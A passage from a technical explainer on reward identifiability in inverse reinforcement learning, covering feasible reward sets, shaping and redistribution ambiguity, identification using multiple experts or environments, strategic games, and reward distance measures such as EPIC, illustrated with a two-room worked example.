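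The observer learns even less if the demonstrator never visits some states. If the demonstrator starts in B, it stays there, and the observer never sees what it would do in A. The possible rewards then fill about 139 degrees, where $y < 0$ and $y < -0.88x$, so $x$ can take any value if $y$ is low enough. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Rewards in unvisited states can vary widely, but if they are very high, the rewards for actions that lead there must be low enough to keep the demonstrator away.

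### Choosing one reward from the set

Most algorithms return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing among those that fit the demonstrations. *Lecture 23* of a course at the Indian Institute of Science calls this rule a secondary objective and gives maximum margin as an example.

A margin rule prefers rewards under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by a lot. One version adds up, over all states, the gap in Q-value between the demonstrator's action and the best alternative, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the rewards. Suppose the reward for each action in each room must lie between −1 and 1. The total gap is 2.76 times the reward for staying in B, minus 0.76 times the reward for moving in A, minus the rewards for the other two actions. With a penalty weight of 2, only a nonzero reward for staying in B can increase the gap by more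 than it increases the penalty, so the rule sets the other three rewards to zero and returns exactly the true reward.

The rule is right here only because it selects simple rewards and the true reward happens to be simple. A demonstrator with the habit reward would behave the same way, so the rule would return the same answer and be wrong.

Bayesian IRL keeps all the rewards and gives each a probability. The relative probability of two rewards after seeing data $D$ is

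$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_2)}.$$

If both rewards predict the same behaviour, the last factor is 1 however much data there is. An observer who starts by thinking the true reward is three times as likely as a shaped version of it will still think so after a million demonstrations. The margin rule is closely related to this Bayesian approach. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's margin algorithm finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

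Maximum-entropy methods grew out of a different approach, which matches the expert's totals of known features. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises a weighted sum of these features. If the learner's policy has the same expected discounted total for every feature as the expert's, both policies earn the same expected discounted reward under any weights. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

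Many policies may produce the same feature totals, and maximum causal entropy IRL picks the one whose choices are most random. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers in this calculation, one for each total that has to match. This determines the policy, but the weights are still ambiguous. With one feature for each action in each room, there are four weights, and shaping can change them in two independent directions without affecting the policy.

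Gradient ascent does not resolve this ambiguity. The gradient is the difference between the expert's feature totals and the model's, and it is zero in both shaping directions because shaping shifts the value of every policy equally. The weights therefore keep their initial values in those directions.

Rawat and Rust also relay an objection to margin methods from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who developed maximum causal entropy IRL. Margin methods treat the demonstrated behavior as clearly better than the alternatives, but real demonstrators make mistakes and care about things the features leave out. Probabilistic models allow for mistakes and can also learn more from the same demonstrations, because they use the frequency of mistakes as evidence about the reward.

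### Comparing sources of data

Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit the data instead of choosing one. Any source of data divides the possible rewards into groups. Two rewards are in the same group if unlimited data from that source would look the same under both. They call this division the invariance partition of the source.

Partitions give a way to compare sources. A source $f$ is *no more ambiguous than* $g$, written $f \preceq g$, if

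$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. Here $g$ can be another source of data, in which case $f$ reveals at least as much about the reward. It can also be something the user wants to compute, and the condition is then the earlier test for harmless ambiguity. Anything that can be computed from $f$ is at least as ambiguous as $f$, so processing the data never removes ambiguity.

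On the map of the two rooms, the partition for optimal demonstrators has nine groups. Four are wedges, one for each way of choosing a single best action in both rooms. Four are the rays between the wedges, where the actions in one room tie. The last is the origin, where the actions in both rooms tie. The partition for policy orderings is much finer, with each ray from the origin as its own group, because rewards on the same ray differ only in scale. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows $\beta$, each point is its own group.

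A Boltzmann demonstrator is therefore strictly less ambiguous than the policy ordering, which is strictly less ambiguous than an optimal demonstrator. Here are the main results of Skalse and colleagues for a fixed, known environment:

| What the observer knows exactly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Q-function of a known policy, optimal Q-function or soft Q-function | S'-redistribution |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | S'-redistribution and shaping |
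| Maximally supportive optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Returns of all full trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero in start states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all start states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
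| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Scale; rewards for impossible transitions; sometimes more |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least what noisy ones leave open, plus scale |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | What noisy comparisons of full trajectories leave open, plus scale |

"Noisy" here means Boltzmann noise with a known $\beta$, and a full trajectory is one that begins in a start state and never ends.

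The result for Q-functions comes from rearranging the Bellman equation. The average reward for an action is its Q-value minus the expected discounted value of the next state. For example, the optimal Q-value of staying in B is 10 and the discounted value of being in B one step later is 9, so the average reward for staying there must be 1. The same calculation gives the average reward for all four choices in the two rooms, whereas a Boltzmann policy gives only two numbers.

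Some sources cannot be ranked by how much they reveal about the reward, because each reveals something the other does not. An observer who knows the Q-function can rule out shaping but cannot detect redistribution. The returns of full trajectories reveal redistribution on reachable transitions but do not rule out all shaping, so an observer learns more from both sources than from either alone.

### What mistakes reveal

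The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in the two rooms, with $\beta = 1$, moves from A with probability 0.7064 and stays in B with probability 0.8674. The observer can see that these are the best actions because they are the most frequent. Comparing their frequencies with those of the mistakes gives the optimal advantages:

$$A^\star(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

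For staying in A this is log(0.2936/0.7064) = −0.88, and for moving from B it is log(0.1326/0.8674) = −1.88. Staying has a reward of 0, so an agent that stays in A for one step loses a tenth of the value of A, and that value is therefore 8.78. The observer can now recover the exact point on the map, with $x$ = 0.82 × 8.78 = 7.2 and $y$ = −1.88 − 0.72 × 8.78 = −8.2.

An optimal demonstrator never stays in A, so the observer can't tell whether staying there would reduce the return by 0.88 or 88. Skalse and colleagues describe this as the difference between ordinal information, which gives only the order of the options, and cardinal information, which also gives the size of the gaps between them.

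If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, they learn slightly less from the data. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so the observer can narrow the reward down only to a ray instead of a point. All rewards on that ray rank policies the same way, so the observer doesn't need to know $\beta$ to choose between policies in the same environment.

Not knowing the form of the noise is much worse. Suppose the demonstrator picks the wrong action 5% of the time in both rooms, regardless of how much reward the mistake loses. The frequency of mistakes then carries no information about the reward, and the data show only that the reward lies in the wedge. If the observer applies the Boltzmann formula anyway, both advantages come out as log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, which are the advantages of the habit reward multiplied by 2.94. The observer would reach this answer for every true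 reward in the wedge, and more data would only increase the observer's confidence in it.

Comparisons of trajectories work in a similar way. In this method, a person looks at two examples of behaviour and says which is better. A common model gives the probability of preferring $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1))}},$$

where $G$ is the return. If the options include short fragments, this reveals the reward for every transition that can happen. With $\beta = 1$, a person who compares one step of staying in B with an empty fragment prefers the step 73.1% of the time, which means that the step is worth exactly 1. Nobody could show a person an empty fragment in practice, and Skalse and colleagues point out that the result relies on very flexible comparisons, as well as on unlimited data and the exact form of the noise.

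Comparing only full trajectories reveals differences in return, so it can't detect a change that adds the same amount to every return. In the two rooms, all full trajectories start in A, so these comparisons can't detect shaping with $\Phi(B) = 5$. They easily detect the redistributed reward from earlier because it changes the returns of individual trajectories, but no demonstration could reveal its −20 for a stuck door.

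Noiseless comparisons give only the order of the returns. In the two rooms, where the true reward is zero for every possible transition except staying in B, noiseless comparisons of fragments are enough to determine the reward up to scale. In other environments, they don't even determine the best policy. Suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a certain reward of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble is better, with an average of 5. If the 10 were a 7, the person would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble's average would be 3.5 and the certain 4 would be better. The person's comparisons can distinguish these two cases if they answer with Boltzmann noise, but not if they always answer correctly.

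Asking an agent directly about its preferences between lotteries also solves this problem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if the agent is rational, these preferences determine its utilities up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. When the lotteries are over trajectories, the utilities are returns. In a fixed environment, every policy is a lottery over trajectories, so these preferences also determine how the agent ranks policies.

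### The same result in economics

Economists found the same ambiguity while studying dynamic discrete choice. Their usual model leads to the MCE formula, so the ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on the difference between two soft Q-values. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q^S(s,a)-Q^S(s,a').$$

Adding any number $B(s)$ to all the Q-values in a state leaves these differences unchanged. The soft value of the state rises by $B(s)$ too, and the soft Bellman equation then shows what must have happened to the reward:

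$$\mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,s') + B(s) - \gamma B(s')].$$

This is shaping with $\Phi = -B$, possibly combined with redistribution. Two rewards with the same MCE policy can't differ in any other way. Economists usually write rewards that depend only on the state and action, so there is nothing to redistribute and the rewards can differ only by shaping.

Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who proved it for entropy-regularised IRL in 2021. Rawat and Rust also trace the problem to work by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993 and by Rust in 1994.

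The logarithm of the policy is always one reward that fits. For the MCE demonstrator in the two rooms, it gives −0.41 for moving from A, −1.08 for staying in A, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.84 for moving from B. An agent with this reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour without looking ahead, because the soft value of both rooms is zero. Shaping turns the true rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0 into these values, so both reward functions rank all policies in the same way.

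The standard solution in economics is to assume that one action in each state has a known reward, usually 0. Kang calls it the anchor action. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. If the anchor pays 0, the soft value function must satisfy

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\text{anchor}] - \log\pi(\text{anchor}\mid s),$$

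which contains no unknown rewards. The observer can solve it for $V$, use the choice probabilities to find the Q-values, and subtract the discounted future value to get the rewards.

If we use staying as the anchor in both rooms, the values are 10.8 for A and 1.73 for B. The rewards for moving are then 7.2 and −8.2, the same $x$ and $y$ as before. The map already used this anchor, since it set the reward for staying to 0.

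Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour in new conditions. The two-room example supports both views. The assumption is false there, because the true reward for staying in B is 1, but the recovered reward still ranks every policy correctly in the original building. In the rewired building, where *move* does nothing in A and *stay* leads to B, the recovered reward is 7.2 every time the agent chooses *move* in A. An agent that optimises it stays in A forever and gets no true reward. The anchor is therefore harmless for choosing between policies in the original environment, but it must be true to predict behaviour in another one.

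The results so far assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Economists often don't know them, or don't know what the people they study believe about them. They can't infer both beliefs and rewards from behaviour alone, but knowing the reward can help them infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

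### Continuous states and actions

Most of these proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm has continuous positions and forces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result for entropy-regularised demonstrators to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes that the demonstrator encounters with probability zero. The shaping potential can vary from step to step, as long as it is zero after the last step.

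Changes of the second kind arise only in continuous spaces or in places the demonstrator can't reach. For example, changing the reward for a single value of a continuous force makes no difference, because the demonstrator has zero probability of choosing exactly that value. Whatever its reward, an entropy-regularised demonstrator gives every range of actions some probability, so the same events have probability zero for all such demonstrators.

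When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the flat directions of the loss, in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour, are the same for all weights. Researchers who know the environment can therefore calculate the curvature of the loss at any convenient set of weights, such as all zeros. This tells them, before they collect any demonstrations, which combinations of weights demonstrations could never reveal.

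## Can more environments, more experts or stronger assumptions settle the reward?

Shaping and redistribution do no harm while the agent acts in the building where the observer watched the demonstrator, but people often want to use the reward elsewhere. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to a warning from the economist Robert Lucas. People change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a pattern fitted to their past behaviour may fail to predict their response. Predicting it requires the actual reward, which one set of demonstrations rarely provides. Adding demonstrations from a second environment often provides it, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

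### What a change of dynamics does

The redistributed reward from the two-room example, 5 for getting through the door and −20 for finding it stuck, averages −7.5 per attempt if the door opens only half the time. An agent that keeps trying then has a value of

$$v = -7.5 + 0.9\,(0.5\times 10 + 0.5\,v), \qquad v \approx -5.45.$$

Staying in A earns 0, so it is now optimal. Under the true reward, an agent that keeps trying earns 4.5/0.55 ≈ 8.18, and moving is still better. The two rewards have different optimal policies once the door's chance of opening drops below about 59%.

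Skalse and colleagues prove that the damage can be almost unlimited. Let $\tau_1$ be the dynamics during learning and $\tau_2$ the dynamics during use, and let $L(s,a)$ be any function at all. Some redistribution $R_2$ of the true reward under $\tau_1$ then satisfies

$$L(s,a) = \sum_{s'} R_2(s,a,s')\,\tau_2(s'\mid s,a)$$

for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. In the two rooms, the proof comes down to two equations. If success pays $u$ and failure pays $w$, then $0.8u + 0.2w = 0$ keeps the old average and $0.5u + 0.5w = L$ sets the new one. The solution is $u = -2L/3$ and $w = 8L/3$, which gives 5 and −20 for $L = -7.5$. Someone who wanted each attempt to be worth a million could set $u$ to about −667,000 and $w$ to about 2,667,000. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

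The theorem applies to every source of data that cannot detect redistribution, including all demonstrations, but it sets no limit on the size of the rewards. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, redistribution can change the average reward for trying the door by at most 0.0125 when the door's chance of opening changes by one percentage point.

It also relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Shaping is still a problem, because averaging a shaped reward over outcomes under the old dynamics gives a reward that is no longer a shaping of the true reward under the new dynamics.

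The logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is an extreme case of a reward that always fits an MCE demonstrator with $\beta = 1$. It makes the soft value of every state zero whatever the dynamics, so an agent with this reward repeats the old policy in every environment. In the rewired building, where *stay* leads from A to B and *move* does nothing in A, the agent still chooses *move* in A 66% of the time, whereas the demonstrator, with the true reward, would do so only 33% of the time. IRL with this reward therefore does no more than behavioural cloning. Cao and colleagues similarly observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume a demonstrator who ignores the future.

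### A second demonstrator in a different building

For an MCE demonstrator with a known $\beta$, every state-action reward that fits has the form

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}[v(s')],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. It is the demonstrator's soft value function under that reward, and the policy says nothing about it. Now suppose a second demonstrator has the same reward but faces different dynamics or a different discount factor. Its policy gives a second expression for $r$, with its own unknown $v$. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, or $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|$ equations in $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns.

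Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1(s,a)}[w_1(s')] = w_2(s)-\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2(s,a)}[w_2(s')]$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. The condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Write $T^i_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$ in environment $i$. Two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

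$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

The missing 1 corresponds to the constant, which cannot be inferred from any behaviour. The matrix contains no rewards or policies, so a researcher who knows the dynamics can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.

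The original two rooms and the version with the 50% door pass this test, with a rank of 3. Staying has the same effect in both buildings, so the implied reward for staying matches only if the value function changes in the same way in both. Suppose the change raises the value of B by $k$ relative to A. The implied reward for moving from A then falls by $0.72k$ in the first building but by $0.45k$ in the second. Both demonstrators have the same reward, so $k$ must be zero.

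This works with exact policies, but the two demonstrators' policies differ only slightly. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator with the worse door moves from A with probability 0.649 instead of 0.661 and stays in B with probability 0.834 instead of 0.841. After about 2,300 visits to A, an error of one percentage point in the estimated probability of staying there is typical. If the observer overestimates this probability by that much for the second demonstrator, the least-squares estimate of the reward for moving in A, relative to staying there, changes from 0 to about −0.4.

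Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this sensitivity by the ratio of the largest singular value of the linear system to the second smallest. The ratio is about 63 for the 50% door. If the second demonstrator is in the rewired building instead, the ratio is about 10, so the same errors in the policies distort the recovered reward much less.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition can't guarantee transfer when the observer has only a sample of demonstrations. They replace it with principal angles, which measure how far apart the shaping directions of two environments are. The angle is about 2 degrees for the 50% door and about 59 degrees for the rewired building, leaving out the constant direction that all environments share. They can guarantee approximate transfer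 to any dynamics with two sufficiently different environments, but with one demonstrator, only for small changes in the dynamics. Their 2023 paper on constrained IRL had already shown that transfer to arbitrary new dynamics and constraints requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

Errors in the estimated dynamics matter too, because a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition still holds for the true dynamics if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2|\mathcal{A}|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. For the 50% door, this guarantee requires the observer to know its chance of opening to within about 0.8 percentage points.

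Two demonstrators with different discount factors can also be enough, even in the same building. Subtracting the two expressions for the reward shows that any remaining ambiguity $w_1, w_2$ must satisfy

$$w_1-w_2 = T_a(\gamma_1w_1-\gamma_2w_2)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, only a constant function has the same expected next value under all of them. The exact condition, which the two rooms satisfy, is that the differences $T_{a_1}-T_a$, stacked together, have rank $|\mathcal{S}|-1$. An observer would need two people with the same reward and known but different levels of patience, which sounds hard to find. Rolland and colleagues suggest a more realistic source, a single expert whose environment changes over time while the reward stays fixed.

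All these results assume a reward that doesn't depend on the next state. Without that assumption, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains however many environments with the same discount factor are observed, because shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in all of them. For the same reason, shaping does no harm in a new environment with that discount factor.

### When no number of demonstrators is enough

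Suppose the weather changes on its own and the demonstrator likes rain. The average amount of rain is the same under every policy, so no behaviour can reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues call a variable like the weather exogenous and prove that when one is present, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts, even if the weather follows different patterns in their environments.

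But the observer may not need to know how much the demonstrator likes rain. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which every reward that fits two experts produces the right policy in a third environment. Adding a third expert to the linear system introduces $|\mathcal{S}|$ new unknowns, the values of the states in that environment. If the rank rises by exactly $|\mathcal{S}|$, the new equations determine only those values and add no constraint on the reward, so any reward that fits the first two experts also gives the right policy in the third environment. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two experts gives the wrong policy there.

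They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind pushes the agent and changes independently of the agent's actions. Adding experts revealed more about the reward until there were four, after which more experts didn't help. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it produced the right policy under a new wind distribution. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

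A second experiment used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The state combines capital and productivity and has 400 possible values. Observing the firm under two levels of productivity noise, 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The transfer condition still held for a third environment with a noise level of 0.6, so a reward can apparently remain quite uncertain and be good enough for a very different market.

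In the same model, Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. Two experts were then enough to determine all three weights exactly. Not even the usual added constant was left undetermined, because no combination of the three features is constant. This approach requires knowing the right features. If the reward depended on something else, the result would be wrong weights or a failure to fit.

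### Letting the learner choose the tasks

The methods above use the demonstrator's noise to measure differences in reward. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) get similar information from an optimal demonstrator by adding known rewards to the unknown one. The human has a fixed reward $\theta$ for each state, such as a driver's preference for being considerate, and each task adds its own reward $R$, such as points for parking.

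If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the reward by binary search. It fixes the reward of one reference state at 0 and builds an environment where every other state offers two options, staying there forever or going to the reference state. The demonstrator stays if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. By adjusting $R$, the learner halves the range of possible values for $\theta(s)$ with each demonstration. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01. The number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration tests all of them at once.

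Few people will demonstrate behaviour in a series of artificial worlds. In the harder version of the problem, the learner has no control over the tasks and must act first. The human gives a demonstration only when the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and uses the one at the centre to choose its policy. Each demonstration shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains. With $d$ unknown reward parameters, it makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

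This guarantee is about mistakes, and the learner may never identify the reward. While the same task repeats, the learner can do well by copying the first demonstration without learning anything more, but it may make new mistakes when the task changes. The method also needs a human who can tell when a policy is significantly worse than their own.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed but the learner can choose the added rewards. The learner can then identify the reward only if the environment allows policies that differ enough in which states they visit. If every policy spends the same amount of time in some state, the learner cannot determine that state's reward, whatever rewards it adds.

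### Assumptions about the reward

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make a single MCE demonstrator sufficient. Actions in the same state then differ only in where they lead, so the observer can infer the values of the next states from the actions' relative frequencies. Cao and colleagues' condition for identification up to a constant is the same one Rolland and colleagues give for two discount factors. For deterministic environments, they also give a graphical version, in which two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The observer can identify the reward if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

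Unlike many assumptions, the assumption that the reward depends only on the state can sometimes be shown to be false from observed behavior. In the original two rooms with $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of moving from A are 0.666, which implies that B is worth 0.93 more than A. The log-odds of staying in B are 1.666, which implies a difference of 2.31. No state-only reward explains both, so the observer can tell that the reward depends on the action. If a state-only reward does fit, the true reward may still depend on the action, because shaping can sometimes turn a reward that depends on the action into one that doesn't.

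Knowing how many steps a task lasts can also help. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies MCE demonstrators in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same throughout. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the demonstrator's probability of following a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return, so the observer learns the returns of all trajectories from the same start, up to a shared constant. Each trajectory then gives a linear equation whose coefficients are the number of times it uses each state-action pair. The observer can solve these equations for the reward of each state-action pair if the trajectories are varied enough.

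The two-room example shows why a deadline helps, even with a random door. Suppose the demonstrator has $\beta = 1$, starts in A and makes just two choices. On the last step the future doesn't matter, so its even split between the actions in A shows that they have the same reward. Its 73.1% preference for staying in B shows that the reward for staying there is 1 higher than for moving. On the first step, it moves from A 61% of the time. The only reason to favour moving is that B has a higher value on the last step, and the size of the preference implies a difference of 0.62. Together with the last-step choices, this shows that the reward for staying in B is exactly 1 higher than for staying in A, which could not be determined in the endless version.

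Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments, provided that the agent can reach every state at a common time and its possible action sequences produce enough different patterns of visits. An environment where every route alternates between two groups of states does not meet these conditions. Adding $c$ to every reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other leaves behaviour there unchanged. Random dynamics can also leave the demonstrator with no control. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state's reward is 10 higher than the others', but the demonstrator cannot make reaching it more likely, so it chooses actions at random.

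The deadline results depend on the reward staying constant. If it can change at every step, an observer faces the time-varying shaping described by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and can no longer learn anything about earlier steps from the last one. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) don't require a constant reward, but prefer one that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finding the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, then repeats this for the steps before it. It never has to revisit a choice, because shaping with a fixed potential can make a constant reward for one stretch compatible with whatever values the stretch after it begins with.

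The algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. Several rewards may still be possible within a stretch, and when a stretch lasts only one step, the usual shaping ambiguity remains in full. Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from as few features as possible when nobody knows the features in advance. This requires minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so they use convex approximations. Both preferences apply Occam's razor. They help when the demonstrator's motives are simple, but the demonstrations alone can't confirm that.

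### Acting on the whole feasible set

An observer with no second environment and no trustworthy assumption can keep the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the observed behavior. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli estimate this set but leave open what an agent should do with it. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways for an agent to use the set when it must act in a new environment.

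The agent could pick any reward in the set and hope it is right, which is what many IRL algorithms do in effect. It could instead minimise its worst possible loss over the set. This is cautious but generally hard to compute, and it requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the worst loss is infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss. The average is surprisingly easy to handle because policy value is linear in the reward. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards with weights that add up to 1,

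$$\mathbb{E}_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\big[J_R(\pi)\big] = J_{\bar R}(\pi),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward, or centroid. The best achievable value under each reward doesn't depend on the agent's choice, so the policy with the lowest average loss is simply the optimal policy for $\bar R$.

The result depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies before any data arrive. In the two rooms, suppose the reward for each action in each room is an independent, uniformly random number between −1 and 1. Moving from the first room and staying in the second is optimal with probability 34%, as is the reverse. Moving from both is optimal 29% of the time, but staying in both only 3.5% of the time. Staying in both is rarely optimal because the agent can collect the reward for staying at every future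 step, so even a small difference in that reward between the rooms makes it worth switching.

Lazzati and Metelli construct weights that treat all policies the demonstrator might show as equally likely, and derive a formula for the resulting centroid, which they can estimate from recorded demonstrations alone. This gives the agent a sensible policy for a demonstrator drawn at random from the feasible set, but that policy may still be poor for the actual demonstrator's reward.

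### When the environment includes another player

In a game, a player's best action depends on what the other players do, so their strategies act as part of the dynamics. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it with some noise. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better strategy.

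Suppose a ranger patrols the north of a park half the time and the south the other half. One poacher gets a reward of 1 in the north and 0 in the south, whether or not the area is guarded. Another gets 3 in the north when it is unguarded and −1 when it is guarded, and in the south gets 1 when it is unguarded and −1 when it is guarded. Under this patrol, both average 1 in the north and 0 in the south, so with the noise parameter $\beta = 1$ both go north 73% of the time, and no amount of observation under this patrol will distinguish them. If the ranger now guards only the north, the first poacher still goes there 73% of the time, but the second goes only 12% of the time.

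Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, whichever fixed strategy the leader uses while observing, it can't reliably bring its loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. This is worse than failing to find the exact reward, because the learned reward fails at the one task the leader needs it for.

The leader has an advantage over an ordinary observer because it can change the follower's situation by changing its own strategy. Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses strategies that are informative about the follower's reward. After $K$ rounds, the leader's loss is at most about $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of reward features. They also prove that no algorithm can shrink the loss faster than $1/\sqrt{K}$ in every game. The guarantee assumes that the follower responds to each strategy according to its real preferences,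 but a poacher who knew that the ranger was experimenting might have reason to respond differently.

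## How did the first distances that ignore shaping work?

Benchmarks usually come with a known true reward, so researchers can compare a learned reward with it directly. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances between rewards as particularly suitable for this case, because computing one doesn't require training an agent. EPIC (2020) and DARD (2022) were the first distances to ignore potential shaping, but neither ignores S'-redistribution.

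### Why simpler checks mislead

The most direct measure is the Euclidean distance, which squares the difference between the two rewards on each transition, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Over the six possible transitions in the two rooms, shaping with $\Phi(B) = 5$ puts a reward about 6.8 away from the true one, although both rank all policies in the same order. A reward that gives an extra 0.5 for staying in A is only 0.5 away, but it changes the ranking. Under the true reward, an agent that never leaves A earns 0, while one that always tries to reach B and then picks its action there by tossing a coin earns 3.05. The extra 0.5 raises the first agent's total to 5 and leaves the second's at 3.05.

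A worse reward can have a lower error on a test set than a better one. Over 1,000 steps recorded from the sensible agent, which tries the door only 1.25 times on average, the habit reward has a mean squared error of about 0.001. The shaped reward is off by 0.5 at nearly every step and has a mean squared error of about 0.27, more than 200 times as large. But the shaped reward is safe to optimise in any building, while the habit reward fails in the rewired one.

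For a long time, researchers usually tested a learned reward by training an agent on it and scoring the agent's behaviour with the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. A good reward can fail the test if training goes badly, and a bad one can pass because the test covers only one environment. The habit reward, for example, would pass in the original rooms.

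### EPIC's canonical form

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to avoid all three problems. To compare two rewards, EPIC first maps each to a standard representative, so that a reward and any shaped version of it have the same representative. This step is called canonicalisation. EPIC then measures how strongly the two representatives correlate.

The canonical form of a reward is

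$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

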